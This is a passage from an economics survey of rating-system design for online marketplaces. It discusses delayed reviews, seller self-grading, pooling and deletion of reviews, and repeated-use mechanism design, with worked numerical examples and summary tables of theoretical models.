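| Same | Average ratings | +£0.43 | +42 points |
| Different | Average ratings | −£0.04 (not significant) | −6 points (not significant) |
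| Different | Separate ratings from each age group | +£0.35 | +19 points |
| Different | Ratings hidden until a quiz had five | −£0.05 (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |
| Different | Personal recommendation | +£0.31 | +43 points |

Where tastes differed, average ratings shifted money between the two groups instead of raising the total. For each star by which the young people's quiz led in average rating, young participants earned £0.77 more and older ones £0.19 less, though the £0.19 drop could be due to chance. This test was not in the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the other tests. Which quiz led depended partly on who arrived early, and the order of arrival was random.

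Bohren and colleagues hoped that hiding the first few ratings would make results depend less on who arrived first. It did, but the results then depended on which quiz first collected five ratings, and they varied as much as before.

This result counts against one argument for delay, that holding back a few early reviews is enough to give later buyers a better start. It is much weaker evidence about the theories that favor delay. The experiment had no sellers, so delay could not make anyone work harder, which is the purpose of hiding the count in the review aggregator. The quizzes never changed, so there was no bad news to postpone, unlike in *Beeps*. Nobody steered participants toward the quiz with too few ratings, which Che and Hörner's designer would do.

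The researchers also tested delayed ratings only where tastes differed. Ordinary ratings did not raise average earnings there, so releasing the same ratings later had little chance of doing so. A trial where tastes agree would be more informative. The estimated effect on earnings is also imprecise enough to allow for a gain of about £0.25. Since *Beeps* predicts longer trade rather than better choices, the share of people who buy is a fairer test of it, but that share did not rise either.

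### What a seller's own word is worth

Other models in this literature concern how far a record can make a seller's claims believable. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) studied this with 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. Sellers paid an outside company to grade the card in 4% of listings, graded it themselves in 33%, and made no claim in 63%.

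Their model explains when buyers can believe a seller's own grade. Suppose a good card is worth V, a bad one is worth nothing, and a share π of cards are good. A seller with a bad card gets πV by saying nothing. A false grade brings V but costs φρ in lost reputation, where ρ is the seller's current reputation and φ measures how much a lie damages it. Honesty pays if

V < φρ / (1 − π).

With π at 0.3 and φ at 0.5, a seller with the highest reputation of 1 can vouch for cards worth up to 0.71, and one with a reputation of 0.5 can vouch for cards worth up to 0.36. Above these limits, buyers only partly believe the seller. If outside grading costs 0.2, it becomes the better choice for a good card worth more than 1.0 for the first seller and more than 0.64 for the second.

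The listings follow this pattern. Sellers with better reputations graded more cards themselves, and expensive cards were more likely to have an outside grade. A one-unit rise on the researchers' reputation scale was associated with sale prices about 8% higher for cards that sellers had graded themselves and about 7% lower for cards with an outside grade. The model can explain why reputation would not raise the price of a card with an outside grade, but not why it would lower it.

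Sellers chose how to grade each card, so the price differences may partly reflect which cards they graded each way. The study also covers only one rating system, so it can't compare designs. Still, it suggests that a public record is most useful for cheap items, where a seller's reputation is worth more than the gain from lying. For expensive items, arranging inspections may help a platform more than refining its ratings.

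### Match the predictions to the evidence

| Theoretical prediction | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse summaries can work better than a full record | eBay's badge affects prices, entry and some sellers' effort; the brokerage rule is ambiguous | Whether hiding the rest of the record helps, since eBay's buyers could see both badge and feedback |
| Stricter thresholds help buyers | Buyers gained about 2% on eBay; Decker's Airbnb estimates point the same way | How much came from fee discounts and search position |
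| Resets give sellers a useful fresh start | Resets after each update discouraged updates on the App Store; studies of credit-record deletion disagree | Resets on a fixed date on a sales platform |
| Delay can extend trade or motivate effort | Hiding the first ratings did not help buyers in one experiment | How sellers respond, and whether delayed warnings extend trade |

*From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reports the field experiment that comes closest to testing how coarse a summary should be. A large shopping site that already had a top badge added a second one that was easier to earn and depended less on a seller's history. The experiment compares two coarse systems, not a coarse system with a full record.

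None of these studies tests the more surprising predictions about whether a platform should hide how many reviews remain before a seller's next assessment, count old good results against a seller, delete good reviews sooner than bad ones, or set cutoffs at random.

A platform could test some rating designs by introducing them in some product categories and not in others. If it changed the ratings of only some sellers within a category, buyers might switch between sellers, and the platform would mistake that shift for a change in total sales. To test the review aggregator, for example, it could assess sellers the same way everywhere but show buyers the running count in only half of the categories. If Best and Quigley are right, buyers in those categories should stop trusting sellers just after an assessment, and sales should fall.

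## Choose summary, weights, deletion and timing together: the unsolved problem

A platform has to set every feature of a rating at once, and the choices affect each other. For example, if it averages reviews over a longer window, each review counts for less, so impatient sellers take less care. Buyers then buy less, fewer reviews come in, and the platform may have to delete old bad reviews sooner to bring sellers back into the market. Most of the theory, like a good experiment, changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, and no model so far covers all of these choices together.

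### The problem in symbols

At each date t, the designer holds a record h_t. A rating policy ρ_t(s | h_t) gives the probability of showing message s when the record is h_t. The designer chooses these probabilities, for every date and every possible record, to maximize

E [ Σ δ^t × w(a_t, e_t, θ_t) ].

Here a_t is 1 if the buyer buys and 0 if not, e_t is the seller's effort or honesty, θ_t is quality, and w is the welfare or profit that the designer cares about. Three conditions limit the choice:

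1. **Obedience.** Buyers must find it best to follow the advice, given the rule and everything else they can see.
2. **The seller's incentives.** After every history the seller might have lived through, the intended effort must give the seller the highest expected future income, net of its cost.
3. **Evidence.** The next record adds today's message and the buyer's decision. It adds a review, which depends on e_t and θ_t, only if there was a sale.

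In the one-phone example, the designer had to choose two numbers, the probability of recommending a good phone and the probability of recommending a bad one. If each month can bring a good review, a bad review or no sale, there are about 3.5 billion possible records after 20 months, and the designer needs a rule for each.

### Why the one-shot methods fail

In the one-shot problem, the designer could choose any posteriors that averaged to the prior and work out the messages afterward. In a repeated market, the prior depends on the rule, because the rule affects how much care sellers take. Two rules can also give today's buyers identical posteriors but affect sellers differently. Under the two-thirds rule, for example, a buyer who sees only the current rating learns the same whether the designer tosses the coin once per seller or every quarter. But if the designer tosses it only once, a seller's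 rating can never change, so the seller has no reason to improve.

The posteriors available tomorrow also depend on who sells today. In the market that Lorecchio and Monte study, buyers buy only if the posterior is at least 1/2. If reviews are right four times in five, one bad review lowers the posterior from 1/2 to 1/5, and it can't fall further because reviews stop once the rating is "don't buy". With a prior of 0.3, posteriors of 1/2 and 1/5 mean that buyers buy a third of the time. A designer who knew each seller's quality could lower the bottom posterior to zero, and buyers would then buy 60% of the time.

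The seller may know things the record doesn't contain. If a seller can either take care or not each month, about a million histories of care could produce the same 20-month record. A seller who skipped the battery test and got a good review anyway knows the review was lucky, and may plan the next month differently from a seller who earned it. The designer therefore has to rule out plans of repeated misbehavior as well as single lapses. Hörner and Lambert avoid this difficulty by considering only equilibria in which effort depends on the date alone.

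Finally, buyers who see old ratings can work out much of what the designer hides. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) builds this into its model. The designer chooses which past signals each person sees, but later people must see at least as much as earlier ones. The designer can therefore delay information but can't withdraw it by deleting old reviews. People have different tastes and choose between two products, so the designer has to balance learning quickly about one product against learning about both. Product quality is fixed, so the designer doesn't have to motivate anyone to improve it.

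### A two-month example

Even with two months and one review, the message that best motivates the seller can differ from the one that best guides buyers. Suppose 40% of sellers are talented, and nobody knows which ones, including the sellers. Each seller can sell one phone a month. The phone can turn out excellent, fair or poor:

| Seller | Excellent | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented, takes care | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
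| Talented, takes no care | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Untalented, takes care | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Untalented, takes no care | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A buyer gains 3 from an excellent phone, breaks even on a fair one and loses 1 on a poor one. The seller earns 1 per sale, and care costs 0.3. In the second month the seller no longer benefits from care and takes none, so the second buyer gains 1 on average from a talented seller and loses 1 on an untalented one.

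If the seller took care in the first month, an excellent phone proves talent, a poor one proves the lack of it, and a fair one leaves the chance of talent at 40%. The second buyer wants to buy only after an excellent phone, and can do so if the designer publishes the review. But care never produces an excellent phone, so the seller has no reason to take care. The first buyer foresees this, expects to lose 0.2 by buying, and doesn't buy. Without a first sale there is no review, so the second buyer doesn't buy either.

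The designer can prevent this by also recommending some sellers whose first phone was fair:

| Second buyer hears "buy" after | Seller's reward for care | Second buyer's gain if the seller took care | Sales over two months | Both buyers' actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent phones only | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent phones and 60% of fair ones | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| All excellent and fair phones | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
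| The same, plus a third of poor ones | 0.33 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.30 |

The first rule guides the second buyer best, and the third motivates the seller most. A designer working for buyers would choose the second rule, which gives the seller just enough reason to take care. A designer who wanted the most sales would choose the fourth. If the second buyer could read the first buyer's review, all four rules would have the same result as the first, and the market would never open.

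Pooling the top results works here because care prevents poor phones without producing excellent ones, as in Saeedi and Shourideh's maintenance case. For the same reason, the example is an exception to a result by Rodina, cited by Hörner and Lambert, that transparency maximizes incentives under general conditions when there is a single round of effort. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find a similar conflict in financial ratings, where the most informative rating leads to the least effort.

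### What the solved cases hold fixed

The main models each solve part of the joint problem:

| Model and main result | Does quality change? | Hidden effort or honesty? | Do sales create the information? | Are old ratings visible? | Who commits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeedi and Shourideh: which results to pool in a single grade | One result only | Yes | No | There are none | Rater |
| Hörner and Lambert: two rates of forgetting maximize effort | Yes | Yes | No | Hidden in the main case, visible in an extension | Rater |
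| Vong: opaque ratings keep competent firms working | No | Yes | No | No | Rater |
| Best and Quigley: an aggregator can replace the seller's commitment | New draw for each sale | Yes | Yes | No | Platform, but not the seller |
| Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo: delete good reviews before bad ones | Yes | Only in an extension | Yes | No | Platform |
| Lorecchio and Monte: two ratings are enough to maximize sales | No in the main case | No | Yes | No | Platform |
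| Che and Hörner: recommend some unproven sellers | No | No | Yes, along with outside research | No in the main case | Platform |
| Renault and colleagues: do the best for today, with exceptions | Yes | No | No | Yes | Adviser |
| Ball: report with a delay that shrinks to zero | Yes | No, the sender sees each action | No | Yes | Sender |
| Ko: truth can beat persuasion when buyers are doubtful | New draw for each sale | No | Yes, if buying reveals quality | Yes | Seller, but buyers may not believe it |
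| Arcaklioglu and Eksin: hold the honesty score at one level | New draw for each sale | Yes | No | Only the current score | Not the seller |

Only two rows combine hidden behavior with evidence that depends on sales. In Best and Quigley's model, each phone's quality is a new draw, so the record can't predict the next phone's quality and the platform only has to keep sellers honest. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo come closest to the joint problem, because their extension lets sellers influence their own changing quality through effort.

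The model is manageable because its reviews are accurate. After each review, the designer knows the seller's quality on that date for certain, so only the latest review and its age matter. If one review in ten were wrong, earlier reviews would matter too, and a single bad review would no longer justify excluding a seller for months. The model is also simpler because buyers see only the current message. A version with noisy reviews and buyers who remember old ratings would be much closer to a real platform but much harder to solve.

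### Recent attempts to combine the pieces

*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) is the most general attempt at this problem. A principal chooses contracts, a technology for producing evidence and a disclosure rule together. Agents have private information and take hidden actions that affect what evidence exists. Tian shows that choosing the best disclosure for each period separately need not be best overall, because disclosure today changes the rewards for producing evidence. The combined loss from hidden information and hidden actions can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses, so a designer can't solve each problem alone and then combine the solutions.

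Tian's principal can use payments, which make the problem easier. In the two-month example, a platform could publish the review and pay the seller 0.6 for a fair phone. Care raises the chance of a fair phone from zero to one half, so the average payment would be 0.30, exactly the cost of care, and the seller would be just willing to take care. Together, the two buyers would gain 0.50, compared with 0.44 under the best rating without payments. A rating designer without a budget has to motivate care by making its advice less accurate. Tian's general results describe conditions that an optimal policy must meet, but not yet a rule that a marketplace could apply. In one of Tian's examples full disclosure is best, while in another the best policy ranges from no disclosure to full disclosure, depending on the value and cost of evidence.

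*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) derives a practical rule from a smaller problem. A platform tests new creators, such as video makers, who choose their quality before they enter. It guarantees each one some early viewers, promotes those who reach a pass mark and can pay them a bounty. Creators' incentive to improve depends on how much a small rise in quality increases their chance of passing. Suppose a creator appeals to half of viewers, and the platform shows the work to 20 people. Raising that share by one percentage point increases the chance of passing by about 3.5 points if the pass mark is 10 successes, but by less than 0.01 points if it is 18.

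Nguyen finds that the platform should provide the guaranteed viewers as early as possible and pay the bounty where the creator is neither almost certain to pass the test nor almost certain to fail it. The right bounty compensates the creator for receiving only part of the revenue. The model combines the cold-start problem with hidden investment, but creators choose quality only once, so it doesn't cover a creator who passes the test and then stops trying.

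Rewarding sellers for high ratings can also make the ratings less informative. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) studies platforms that use ratings both to inform buyers and to award badges and visibility. Suppose that without faking, half of sellers would get the top rating and half the next one down, and that 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are good. If the reward for a top rating leads half of the second group to fake one, only 67% of sellers with the top rating are good, so the rating is still good news but weaker evidence of quality. The paper shows that a large enough reward can make the whole system less informative even if buyers fully understand the manipulation. It assumes that, among sellers who would honestly get the same rating, good and bad sellers are equally likely to fake. In Yasui's model, by contrast, better sellers fake more, so fakes can make ratings more informative.

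*Quality at Stale Prices* (2025) combines hidden quality choices with learning from purchases. Buyers can't see who refused to buy, so they also learn from periods without sales. As they learn, the seller's incentive to supply quality changes. The model has no rating designer, so both effects arise even before a platform decides what to hide.

When buyers return, the designer can also withhold useful information later from those who disobey today, as in *Learning to Design Information* (2026). Suppose one buyer visits the phone market in two months, a third of phones are good, and the platform earns a commission of 2 per sale in the first month and 1 in the second. If the platform applies the two-thirds rule both times, it earns 2 on average. It can instead recommend every phone in the first month and promise the truth in the second if the buyer complies. The buyer loses 1/3 on average in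 the first month and gains 1/3 in the second, so she is just willing to accept, and the platform earns 2.33 on average. The paper proves that such dynamic advice never does worse than repeating the best one-shot advice and sometimes does strictly better. It also shows that the best advice need not depend on the history, so a computer can find it without going through every possible record. These results are for a setting in which the designer has no seller to motivate.

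### Count what sellers report over time

A designer who deals with the same seller many times can also check how often the seller makes each claim. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2026) work out how much this helps and how much the designer can keep secret from someone who uses the same system repeatedly.

In their first example, a seller knows whether demand is low or high, which are equally likely. A buyer values the good at 1/2 or 1, and the probability of the higher value is 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high. If they trade once, the seller can give the good away when demand is low and charge 1.5 when it is high. The buyer doesn't know which price is coming and is just willing to accept, so the seller earns 0.75 on average and takes the whole gain from trade.

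If demand stays the same and the buyer returns, this works only once. A buyer who has paid 1.5 knows the next price will also be 1.5, and leaves. In the long run, the seller does best by charging 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earns about 0.58 per period. Doval and Smolin call a mechanism *calibrated* if people still want to take part and report truthfully once they know everything its repeated use would reveal.

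They prove that, with a single participant, the designer can do no better than to disclose some information at the start and then apply a rule that doesn't depend on what remains secret. If the participant's payoff doesn't depend directly on the secret, full transparency is best. This suggests that a platform gains little in the long run from keeping a fixed badge cutoff secret from patient sellers, who will find it by trial and error. The theorem doesn't undermine the review aggregator, where the seller knows the rule and information is hidden only from buyers, because a buyer who comes once can't experiment.

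The designer can do more if it conditions each decision on the history of reports. Suppose a seller has plenty of stock in half of all months, and a platform wants to give it a promotion slot only in those months. The slot is worth 2 to the seller in those months and 1 in the others. If the platform asks, the seller will always claim to have plenty of stock. But if the platform limits such claims to half of all months, a false claim in a month without plenty of stock gains the seller 1 and uses up a true claim worth 2, so the seller does better by reporting truthfully. In Doval and Smolin's construction, the mechanism corrects the count at the end of each block of reports by replacing further reports with simulated ones until the frequencies are right.

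The designer then has to worry only about *undetectable deviations*, which are lies that leave the frequency of every report unchanged. History-dependent rules help only by weakening the honesty and participation conditions in this way, and they don't let the designer hide more from the participant.

Counting claims is weaker protection in the phone market. Suppose the platform lets a seller say "buy" for only a third of phones. A very patient seller who earns 1 from any sale gains nothing by recommending a bad phone in place of a good one, so it has no reason to lie. But if the seller could get an extra 0.1 for good phones elsewhere, each such swap would earn it 0.1 without changing the count. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies senders who can't commit to a disclosure policy but must keep the frequency of their messages unchanged. It finds that the seller of an asset can't credibly disclose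 anything useful in this setting, even though it would gain from persuasion if it could fully commit. Persuasion is credible only if no series of swaps between states would benefit the sender, a condition called *cyclical monotonicity*.

To catch swaps, a platform needs evidence about the phones themselves, such as the reviews the aggregator counts. Doval and Smolin's model has no reviews and no hidden effort, and it assumes an infinitely patient participant. Their results on repeated use also cover only one participant at a time. Doval and Smolin leave to future work the case of several participants, who could learn from each other's experiments.
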